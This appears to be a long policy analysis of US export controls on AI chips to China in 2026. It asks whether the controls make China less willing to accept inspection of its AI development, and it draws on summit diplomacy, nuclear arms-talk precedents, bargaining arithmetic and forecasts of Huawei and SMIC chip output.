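Inspectors could still learn how well Chinese chips perform in large clusters, which Americans disagree about. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, while Brookings says that China's AI companies no longer need American ones. If inspectors found that Huawei's chips often failed, Washington would have proof that the controls were working and a reason to keep them. If the chips worked well, Congress might try to restrict China's access to the machines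 that make them. An existing bill, the Match Act, would press Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. But good results could also persuade Washington that the controls were pointless. Trump has made that argument himself, warning that China will make its own chips if American companies don't sell them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Beijing can't know which conclusion Washington would draw, so it is safer for China to keep its chips' performance secret.

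It also matters who receives the findings. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also reports that Bessent's department, the Treasury, helped write the November rule. Chinese negotiators who tell the Treasury about their country's AI systems are therefore talking to a department that drafts export controls. This affects even arrangements that are much less intrusive than inspection. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that how long a channel for reporting AI accidents lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

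### Do the controls confirm a belief in containment?

Chinese ministries say the controls are meant to hold the country back. On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington announced the rule on rented chips, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and accused the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries". Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) carried his remarks. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed.

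These statements are good evidence of a grievance but poor evidence about inspection, because neither ministry mentioned it. Both accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. That wording is fairly standard, and a spokesman would probably say much the same about an ordinary tariff.

Better evidence comes from May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI safety. According to The Korea Times, former Biden administration officials say the Chinese side tied progress on safety to the removal of the chip controls. This is the clearest case of the controls hindering cooperation on AI, but the account comes from the American side, which had an interest in explaining why the talks achieved little. The Chinese negotiators may also have linked the two subjects as a tactic, to get something in return for a concession they were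 willing to make anyway.

Chinese suspicion predates the rules of October 2022. In 2019 the US government cut off the Chinese company Huawei from American technology, including semiconductors, partly because it feared that Huawei's equipment would form the backbone of the world's new telephone networks. When the broader controls arrived, Chinese officials who believed the United States was trying to contain China could already cite Huawei as an example.

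### China's refusal of the H200

Beijing did not welcome Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200, which suggests that the controls may not be the main source of Chinese mistrust. American regulators approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 none had bought a chip, according to Brookings. Trump said they "chose not to". Beijing later let a few companies buy limited quantities, according to The Korea Times, and Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold stock in the first half of the year. In November Bessent still described a "paucity" of Chinese orders.

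Brookings offers several explanations, which have different implications. One is that Chinese authorities no longer trust American permission to last. Washington had approved the H20, banned it, and approved it again within a few years. Chinese authorities had then told firms not to buy it, citing security concerns that included a fear of hidden tracking features. If a company built its models around the H200, Washington could cut off the supply just when the models became competitive. If this explanation is right, lifting the controls does not repair the loss of trust they caused. Officials who doubt that a chip license will last a year also have little reason to trust a promise to keep inspectors' reports confidential.

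The other explanations for Beijing's limits on H200 purchases have less to do with the controls. China wants its own chip industry, and foreign chips would take customers from it. Brookings compares this with payment cards. In the early 2000s, Chinese authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while UnionPay, a weaker Chinese network, established itself. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but it did not license Mastercard until 2020, and Mastercard processed its first domestic payment in China in 2024. China protected UnionPay even though nobody was denying it foreign payment cards, so Beijing might well have limited H200 purchases even if Washington had never restricted chip exports.

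Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat who now works at a Beijing think tank, said in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that mistrust had taught the Chinese to carry out their side of a bargain step by step rather than all at once. The article is about trade, where China was on track to meet its 2026 soybean target but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it had promised. If China took the same approach to data centers, it would open a few sites and then wait to see what Washington did, which may be slow but isn't a refusal.

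### From Washington to Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that chip controls had not been a major topic. They were largely absent from the Washington meeting too, and China's Foreign Ministry listed eight results of that summit without mentioning them. By contrast, Xi had regularly raised the controls with President Biden, as Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out in a South China Morning Post article republished by The Korea Times.

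One of the eight was a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The presidents also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Apart from the name, the Chinese and American descriptions were very similar, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

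Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held preparatory talks in New York a few days before the summit. Greer, who attended, said that nobody brought up export controls when they discussed AI safety. Chinese officials had apparently tied progress to the controls in Geneva two years earlier, but this time they agreed to a dialogue and a channel with most of the controls still in place.

Chan attributes the change to China's growing confidence that it can make its own chips. But the United States also said that it had taken national-security export controls "off the table", so Chinese negotiators may have decided not to waste time on them. Triolo suggests that both governments also avoid acknowledging progress on the subject because they face pressure at home not to concede anything. Silence on the controls therefore doesn't prove that Beijing had stopped caring about them, and Triolo expected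 Beijing to retaliate strongly against new ones.

The rule on rented chips soon provided a test. Washington announced it on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and it took effect on the day the presidents met. China's ministries protested and threatened countermeasures. Officials from the two countries had been due to hold an AI dialogue around the summit, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect it. The presidents still discussed AI, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a separate session between officials, so it is unclear whether the new dialogue properly began.

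The accounts of what the two men agreed on AI differ a good deal.

| Source of the account | What the presidents agreed on AI | What it said about chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese readout, in Xinhua | Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control | Nothing |
| Trump, in KJZZ | The two countries will set up "joint guardrails", with no details | China should get only "older chips" |
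| Bessent, in AsiaOne | Humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own | The H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy |

No written statement from the talks includes the understanding that Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The understanding would go further than the two governments' 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also be extremely hard to verify, since an inspector can't tell how much a drone's software will decide by looking at the drone.

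As of November, the United States and China had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of AI incidents but had not settled its scope, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. His example of a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into foreign websites.

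American policy did not soften after the meeting either. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed four days later. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

### What the talks can show about inspection

These events count against the strong claim that controls make all cooperation on AI impossible. China kept talking while Washington tightened the controls, even though it had a reason to walk away three days before the summit. It also did not repeat the condition it had apparently set in Geneva.

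China's agreement to the dialogue and the incident channel is much weaker evidence about its willingness to accept inspection. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that neither includes verification or enforcement, and describes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and prevent misunderstandings. Participating exposes almost nothing China wants to keep secret, because China decides what to report. A state would accept such an arrangement even if the controls had doubled the harm it expected from disclosure, so China's agreement doesn't help show whether the controls have made disclosure more harmful to it.

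China may have kept talking because of the controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said that Beijing needed to stop a "spiral" of additional export controls and that Trump was its best option, according to a syndicated report on NDTV. Trump's administration was divided on chips, and a new Congress that might press for stricter controls was about to take office. On this view, China put up with one insult to avoid several more, and used the talks to stay close to Trump. That would give Beijing a reason to attend meetings and greet a president at the airport, but not necessarily to open a data center to inspectors.

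Asking China to accept inspection would produce better evidence, particularly if it were offered more than one form. China might refuse American inspectors but accept an international team whose findings Washington could not use for export enforcement. That would suggest that it had refused the Americans largely because it feared the controls, or at least the United States. If it refused both, the more likely explanation would be that it wanted to protect secrets about its companies and armed forces. If Beijing cited the controls as its reason for refusing, that explanation would need to be treated with some caution, because governments do not always give their real reasons.

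China's domestic practice offers a hint about the second possibility. Zhao told The Indian Express that regulators can examine a company's training data and algorithms, and that official safety guidance recommends that developers check for dangers during training. But the rules don't give any independent evaluator an ongoing presence inside a Chinese lab. A foreign inspector with regular access to training records would have rights that no independent Chinese expert has. American law does not require such access either, but its absence in China suggests that inspection would meet resistance unrelated to chips.

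### China's record in nuclear talks

China stayed out of nuclear arms talks in 2019 and 2020, when export controls on AI chips were not the issue. The Trump administration began pressing China in 2019 to join the United States and Russia in an agreement to limit nuclear arms, and China's Foreign Ministry said it would not take part in the negotiations. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the Americans put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. The next month Fu Cong, the head of the ministry's arms control department, said China would be happy to join if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. By most outside estimates, the United States then had more than fifteen times as many warheads as China.

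This was more than two years before the chip controls of October 2022. The comparison is imperfect because Washington cut off Huawei in 2019, but China's stated reason was the difference in size between the arsenals, which had nothing to do with Huawei. That reason resembles the complaint about being fixed in second place. For a weaker state, negotiations may make its weakness permanent, and inspection would show a stronger rival where its few weapons are. Being located is more dangerous for a small nuclear force, whose survival may depend on staying hidden, than for a data center.

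China's position has barely changed since. In Shenzhen, Xi, Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin declared that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. An expert named Zheng then told Global Times that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller. As with AI, Beijing accepted talks about risk but showed no interest in limits that outsiders could check.

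The other case came after the controls. Chinese and American officials held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, the first in nearly five years. In July 2024 China suspended them and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Chips were already a source of tension by then, but Beijing did not cite them. The suspension shows that China will break off a security dialogue over an unrelated dispute, even when the dialogue requires very little of it.

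China did not suspend talks over chips in November 2026. Beijing may care less about chips than about Taiwan, which Xi raised again in Shenzhen. Or it may have valued good relations with Trump more than good relations with Biden. Two cases under different presidents aren't enough to tell which. Either way, if China would suspend talks over an arms sale, it might also suspend inspectors' access to its data centers, perhaps in the middle of a training run they wanted to see.

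China accepts some international inspection. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and inspectors visit its chemical plants under that treaty. They work for an organization with nearly worldwide membership, and they inspect American plants under the same rules. But China has resisted opening sensitive sites to a stronger rival that would keep its advantage.

Most of China's reluctance therefore probably predates the chip controls. China refused nuclear negotiations in 2019 because it was weaker, so it would have been wary of an AI agreement with the country that leads in AI even without the controls. The controls have probably added to this reluctance, most clearly because Chinese firms now have smuggled and rented chips to hide and officials have learned that the US can withdraw permission to buy chips within months. The available evidence doesn't show how much the controls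 have added.

How much lifting the controls could achieve depends on how reluctant China was before they existed. In the earlier example, an agreement was worth 15 to the denied state, and the controls raised the harm of disclosure from 10 to 20. The nuclear record suggests that 10 is too low for China. If the harm was already 17 in 2021, China would have refused inspection before the controls, and it would still refuse if Washington lifted them all and offered nothing else.

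## Can the controls be used to win an agreement?

Even if the controls have made China more reluctant to accept inspection, they may still help to overcome that reluctance. Their supporters give two reasons. Washington could use the controls to bargain, by threatening to tighten them or offering to loosen them. It could also use them to protect its lead, because a country that is well ahead can slow down and still be ahead. Many people hold both views, but they call for different policies. To bargain, Washington must sometimes lift a control, or delay or forgo a new one, and each time it gives up some of its lead.

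### A threat that China could avoid

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to reject any agreement on "pacing" AI (slowing the most advanced work without stopping it) that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that Washington must therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Chips are the obvious thing to throttle, since the United States already controls much of the supply.

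A mutual deal would appeal to China because it would also bind American developers. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development shortly before the article appeared, so an American promise to slow down was more believable than a year earlier. The threat of tighter controls is also believable, because Washington has tightened them repeatedly since 2022. But China also has to believe that it would avoid tighter controls by agreeing.

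In the earlier example, the denied state accepted inspection when the cost of racing that it would avoid (c), plus the relief it expected (q·r), at least matched the harm of disclosure (t). A threat adds another term:

c + q·r + (p − p′)·h ≥ t

Here h is the harm that tighter controls would do to China, p is the chance that Washington tightens them if China refuses, and p′ is the chance that it tightens them even if China agrees. Let c be 15 and t be 20, as before, with no relief on offer. If h is 10, the threat works only if agreeing cuts the chance of tightening by at least 50 percentage points. Suppose p is 90 percent. If p′ is 30 percent, agreeing reduces the expected harm by 6, and China accepts. If p′ is 70 percent, agreeing reduces it by only 2, and China refuses even though it is almost sure that Washington will then tighten the controls. In that case, a modest offer could make up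 the difference. If China thinks it has a one-in-five chance of receiving relief worth 15, the offer adds 3, which is just enough.

The events of November 2026 probably raised p′. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the administration meant its rule on rented chips to calm an outcry over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, which had just forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A Chinese promise to admit inspectors could not have prevented the rule, so Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that when the controls tighten depends on American scandals and elections.

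Washington still has controls it could threaten to impose. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, calls the rule's failure to cover data centers inside the United States a "huge loophole". He expects Chinese companies to move their rented computing from Malaysia to Northern Virginia, and wants the Commerce Department to stop them at once. A negotiator might prefer to wait and use that computing as leverage. Washington could cut it off without any ally's help, and could credibly promise to leave it alone because American cloud companies would earn money from it. But Chinese developers would keep training models there during the talks, and those models are why McGuire wants the loophole closed.

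If the US threatened to restrict trade more broadly, China could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for motors and electronics. According to GZERO Media, Trump's 2025 trade war brought "massive – and effective – Chinese retaliation", after which he backed down. If Beijing expects to win such a contest, it may find a broader threat less believable than a narrow one about chips.

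### Slowing down from a position of strength

Dario Amodei wants the controls for a different purpose, which is to keep China from building AI smarter than almost all humans. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued that building such AI would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared that China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, which might help them build better AI and make a temporary lead last. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

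That essay is about winning the race and does not discuss an agreement. By September 2026 Amodei also wanted the leader to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on safety. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety commitments.
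2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restates the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Under this plan, the controls stay in place whether or not China cooperates. He had criticised easing them in January, when he compared selling H200s to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

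ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones. If they kept up their pace, a year's delay by American developers would more than erase that lead. But the article argues that they would slow down too, because they learn so much from American models, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. It concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

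If that is right, denial makes verification less urgent without necessarily making China more willing to accept it. Washington would also have less reason to offer China anything in return for its consent. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes how Amodei's side argues for the strictest possible controls: if full automation of AI research is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can accept them only if something slows China as well. The controls would then substitute for an agreement by limiting how fast China can move, but they would not reveal what it is building or how safely.

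Chinese officials are also likely to read Amodei's essays as confirming Goldstein and Salib's premise. He wrote in 2025 that an American lead might become permanent, though he added that he wanted to prevent military dominance and that everyone should benefit from AI in science and medicine. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wrote in September 2026 that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

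Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) offers a kind of relief from the controls. Democracies would form a coalition to share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries, and would gradually admit other countries that met its standards. One standard is rejecting AI-powered repression. Meeting it would require Beijing to change how it governs, a much larger concession than admitting inspectors. The Toda Peace Institute, which studies conflict resolution, objects that the dangers Amodei describes cross the coalition's borders, and it wants verification methods designed for rivals who don't trust each other.

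His first step has already provided some evidence about disclosure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that American companies have admitted outside evaluators but, to protect their intellectual property, have not given them the full access they promised. A Chinese company would have more to fear from inspectors sent by a rival government than these companies had from evaluators they invited themselves.

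### Does Washington hold the cards?

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now heads the AI Policy Network, claims that American pressure is working. He bases this on a visit to Beijing, which he describes in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published during the May 2026 summit. The Communist Party advisers, heads of AI labs and security strategists he met there complained about export controls, then about limits on rented computing, then about blacklisted companies. They then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk.

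Beall recommends what he calls a competition floor. The United States would compete as hard as it can and tighten its export controls, while cooperating with China on two dangers that neither government can handle alone: AI used as a weapon and AI that escapes control. He asked the two presidents to acknowledge shared risk in a single sentence and to each name an official to work out the details. By September the two governments had done at least that much.

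The complaints show that the controls hurt, but China might still refuse to accept inspection in exchange for their removal. One of Beall's counterparts gave a reason it might. When Beall mentioned that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Beall also says that the 2024 talks in Geneva produced nothing because the United States had no leverage. But the chip controls had been in force for 19 months, and according to the American account, the Chinese side asked for their removal. The Biden administration apparently had something China wanted but was unwilling to trade it. Since Beall would keep tightening the controls in any case, his plan offers China only the benefit of reducing a shared danger, which may be enough for a hotline.

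McGuire says China believes it can catch up, so Beijing may prefer to wait, which is a weakness in Beall's case. McGuire wants to close the routes by which China might catch up. He told ChinaTalk that the November rule also requires a license for any Chinese company to have a chip made at 14 nanometers or more advanced by a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC. If those routes close and Chinese models fall visibly behind, Beijing may start to doubt that it can catch up. Until then, more pressure may only convince it to spend more on its own chips.

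Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the pressure is unlikely to last. Smuggling is widespread, and some traders will always break the rules for enough money. Developers can also make up for scarce chips with better algorithms, as DeepSeek did. Countries benefit from AI partly by putting it to use quickly, and smaller models are often enough for that. Chatham House expects people to get around any single control, so it proposes adding others, such as checks on who can use leading models through the cloud.

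Amodei had already answered the point about algorithms. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, so it had substantial computing power. He also guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year for everyone. Companies spend the savings on training bigger models instead of buying fewer chips. So when DeepSeek finds a better method, American companies can copy it and run it on more hardware.

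The two arguments are partly about different things. Suppose an American developer has five times as many chips as a Chinese one, both know the same methods, and efficiency improves fourfold a year. The Chinese developer can match today's best American model in about 14 months (log 5 ÷ log 4 = 1.16 years). By then the American developer will have a better model, so the controls still preserve a lead, as Amodei says. But they only delay China in reaching any fixed level of capability. Whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon depends on its absolute capability, so for that risk Chatham House is right that chips are not a permanent barrier. In a negotiation, Washington can offer to ease the controls so that China reaches a given level sooner, but that offer will be worth less if Chinese chips improve.

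Chinese technology companies value the chips more than their government does. The companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, but the government held the purchases back (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). The government would have to consent to inspection, and it was willing to do without the chips.

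Huang and others argue that Washington would gain leverage by selling China more chips, because China would have something to lose if it ran on American chips. GZERO Media finds this unconvincing because China already depends on American chips, as the smuggling shows, and is still investing heavily in its own. That is a fair objection to the claim that sales will stop Chinese chipmaking, but it doesn't settle whether importing more chips would give China more to lose in the next few years, which is what matters in a negotiation.

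### What has Washington received for loosening controls?

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks Washington shouldn't bargain with these controls. He told The Wire China in 2025 that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation", because advanced AI will give military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender. If he is right about the stakes, no inspection agreement would justify lifting the controls. His position also supports the official American claim that the controls exist for security and not for economic gain. But if Washington will never lift the controls, it cannot offer to lift them in exchange for anything, including inspection.

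The second Trump administration has been much more willing to trade.

| What Washington loosened | What it received | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software, July 2025 | The resumption of some rare-earth sales | China |
| Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, August 2025 | A promised 15 percent of revenue | Nvidia and AMD |
| Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, December 2025 | A promised 25 percent of revenue | The American sellers |

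In two of the three cases, American companies paid for the relief. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) recounts that Trump first asked for 20 percent of the revenue from the August sales and let Huang bargain him down. Trump said he had discussed the H200 decision with Xi, according to FDD, but the announced terms required money, not access to Chinese data centers or any other security concession. China had less reason to make concessions for relief that Washington was already selling to Nvidia.

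The software case is the best evidence that Washington can exchange a control for a concession. The Wire China reports that the administration restricted the software in May 2025, after China suspended exports of rare earths and magnets, and lifted the restriction once Beijing agreed to resume some sales. The dispute lasted about two months. Each side could see whether the other was delivering, and each could stop again the next day. China could also stop inspections, but it couldn't take back what inspectors had already learned. China had also acted first in the dispute, so Beijing may have learned that retaliation makes American controls negotiable.

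Trading away security controls also makes it harder to keep allies' support. Japan and the Netherlands gave up sales of chipmaking machines to join the American restrictions. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan's government had accepted the loss of profits because it could not accept a conflict with the United States. Japan might lose patience if Washington then eased the controls in exchange for revenue or soybean purchases. Easing them in exchange for inspections would be easier to defend, since Japan would also be safer if outsiders could check Chinese AI development.

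### Can relief outlast the president who grants it?

A Chinese official weighing an offer of relief from the controls would look at how long earlier promises lasted. When Washington reversed its ban on the H20 after three months, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said that the White House had "no real leadership on this issue" (Fortune, 2025). By contrast, at the September 2026 summit the United States declared security controls "off the table", but it tightened them in November.

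It was also unclear in November how firmly the president supported his own government's rule. Julian Gewirtz, a China specialist who served on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Trump had seemed largely unaware of it on the day it came out, shortly before he left to meet Xi. Beijing could hope to talk him out of it, and a threat to tighten controls is weaker if China expects him to give way. An offer to loosen them doesn't become much stronger, because he could later be persuaded to reimpose them.

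Congress is trying to take some of these decisions away from him. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026. As Esposito and Sergi describe it, the bill would:

- give both chambers 30 days to review, and potentially block, any license to export advanced AI chips to a foreign adversary, as Congress already does with arms sales;
- require the government to refuse licenses for chips more powerful than the H200;
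- apply the same refusal to chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that come close to the performance limits, so that companies cannot design new ones to slip just beneath them.

Neither this bill nor the MATCH Act, which targets allies' sales of chipmaking equipment, was law at the start of December 2026. On 2 December, Mowshowitz listed both among the measures Amodei was asking Congress to pass, with MATCH as part of the annual defense authorization bill. GZERO Media expected Congress to attach further export controls to that bill, which was likely to come up for a vote in December.

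The AI Overwatch Act would make a US refusal to relax the controls more believable, but it would also make relief harder to deliver. A president could offer China nothing better than the H200, which Beijing has mostly declined to buy. Congress would also have a month to block any license, and the Democrats, who had just won both chambers, were calling for firmer controls. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of protecting loopholes for China to exploit. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms-control official under Biden, writes in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026) that relaxing the controls contradicts the government's own case for national security.

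But congressional review could also help. A license that Congress had reviewed and let stand would have more political support than one that depended on the president alone, and Chinese officials could expect it to last longer. A law that specified in advance what relief China would receive once inspections began would have the same advantages. Congress would have to want the agreement, however, and so far its bills have dealt only with denying China chips.

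A treaty would be the usual way to bind future presidents. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026), Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, considers a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI accident that kills many people. Such an agreement could be reached quickly, but its promises of relief from the controls might last only while both men are in office.

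The form of relief matters as well, because Washington cannot take back chips it has sold but can cut off Chinese companies that rent them from American data centers. Rhodium Group models a transactional policy of roughly this kind, in which Chinese developers get their American computing through the largest US cloud companies. Renting would be much safer for Washington, which could also learn a good deal about how Chinese companies used the chips, but Beijing would value it less for the same reasons. A gradual exchange might start with rented capacity and move on to sales, but Rhodium thinks a "muddled path" is more likely, in which fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House prevent a full commitment to either policy.

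### Paying for inspection before it works

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on technology, makes the more basic objection that AI commitments cannot be verified at all. If so, Washington would be giving up chips for a promise it could never check. His claim is too strong if it covers limits on the number of chips, but it is more plausible for limits on how a country uses them. Harris, who wants an agreement, also says the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not exist today.

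*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the United States extend its lead over China, partly to increase its leverage in international negotiations, while speeding up research on verification for countries that do not trust each other. Unusually for someone who helped design the Biden administration's controls, Khan now wants to prepare for an agreement. He and Fist work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that also recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly.

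This would require little from the United States and would not involve lifting any control, so China would not have to trust American promises. It would also test whether Chinese officials are willing to discuss inspection in technical detail. But timing remains a problem. American leverage depends on a chip advantage that Chinese manufacturers are trying to end, and the tools that would make inspection worth bargaining for are not ready. If the tools take five years and the advantage lasts three, the United States will lose its leverage two years before the tools are ready.

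## How long will the chip advantage last?

The American advantage in chips gives leverage only until China replaces American chips or evades the controls. Chinese factories can make more and better chips, smugglers can bring in American ones, Chinese firms can rent computing abroad, and developers can learn to train models with less computing. At the end of 2026, Chinese factories were much further behind than their share of the home market suggests, and China got a large part of its computing through smuggling and renting abroad.

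### Chinese chip production

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips and relies on SMIC, the country's most advanced contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in total computing power is wider because Nvidia's chips are far more powerful. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, which makes Huawei's total less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. An H100-equivalent is the computing power, on paper, of one Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100 and a seventh that of Nvidia's B300.

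The chips are weaker partly because SMIC can't buy the best lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. It uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines, which is slower and riskier. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the Taiwanese process that Nvidia is using for its next chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and doubts that SMIC can get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process before then. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire says Huawei is probably stalled at 7 nanometers.

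SMIC can still make more chips of this quality. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, conservatively puts its capacity at 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes a faster plan, in which SMIC would double its 7-nanometer capacity in 2026 and run trial production at 5 nanometers. SemiAnalysis thinks 20,000 wafers a month would cover its baseline forecast for Huawei's AI chips, so processors are not the main shortage.

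The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. By its estimate, only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has started producing HBM3, which South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, though CXMT is said to be making early runs of the next version. Huawei plans to present its own HBM design, with twice as many data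 pins per unit area as the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), but the design won't help much if the share of usable output is as low as CXMT's.

CXMT has plenty of money to work on the problem. It made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, and the factories it is building or planning could double its capacity. Epoch AI's forecast assumes rapid growth, from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even then, with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026, when it still had foreign memory, while Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million. In a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, Huawei reaches 12 to 18 million, less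 than a fifth of Nvidia's forecast output for 2028.

Forecasts like these could underrate Huawei. It announced in 2026 that its next chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule and with twice the performance, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting thousands of them into one system, which Epoch AI considers its most competitive area. But chips with adequate specifications may still not work well enough for training. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia.

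### Why market shares mislead

Chinese suppliers are nonetheless taking over their home market. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. The share held by chip companies led by Huawei and Cambricon would rise from 46 to 56 percent, and the share of chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would rise from 20 to 23 percent. Two months later, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) put the Chinese share of high-end AI chips at nearly 90 percent, but that may be a narrower category, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable. The bank UBS, cited by Hindustan Times, expects Chinese makers to approach 90 percent only in 2028.

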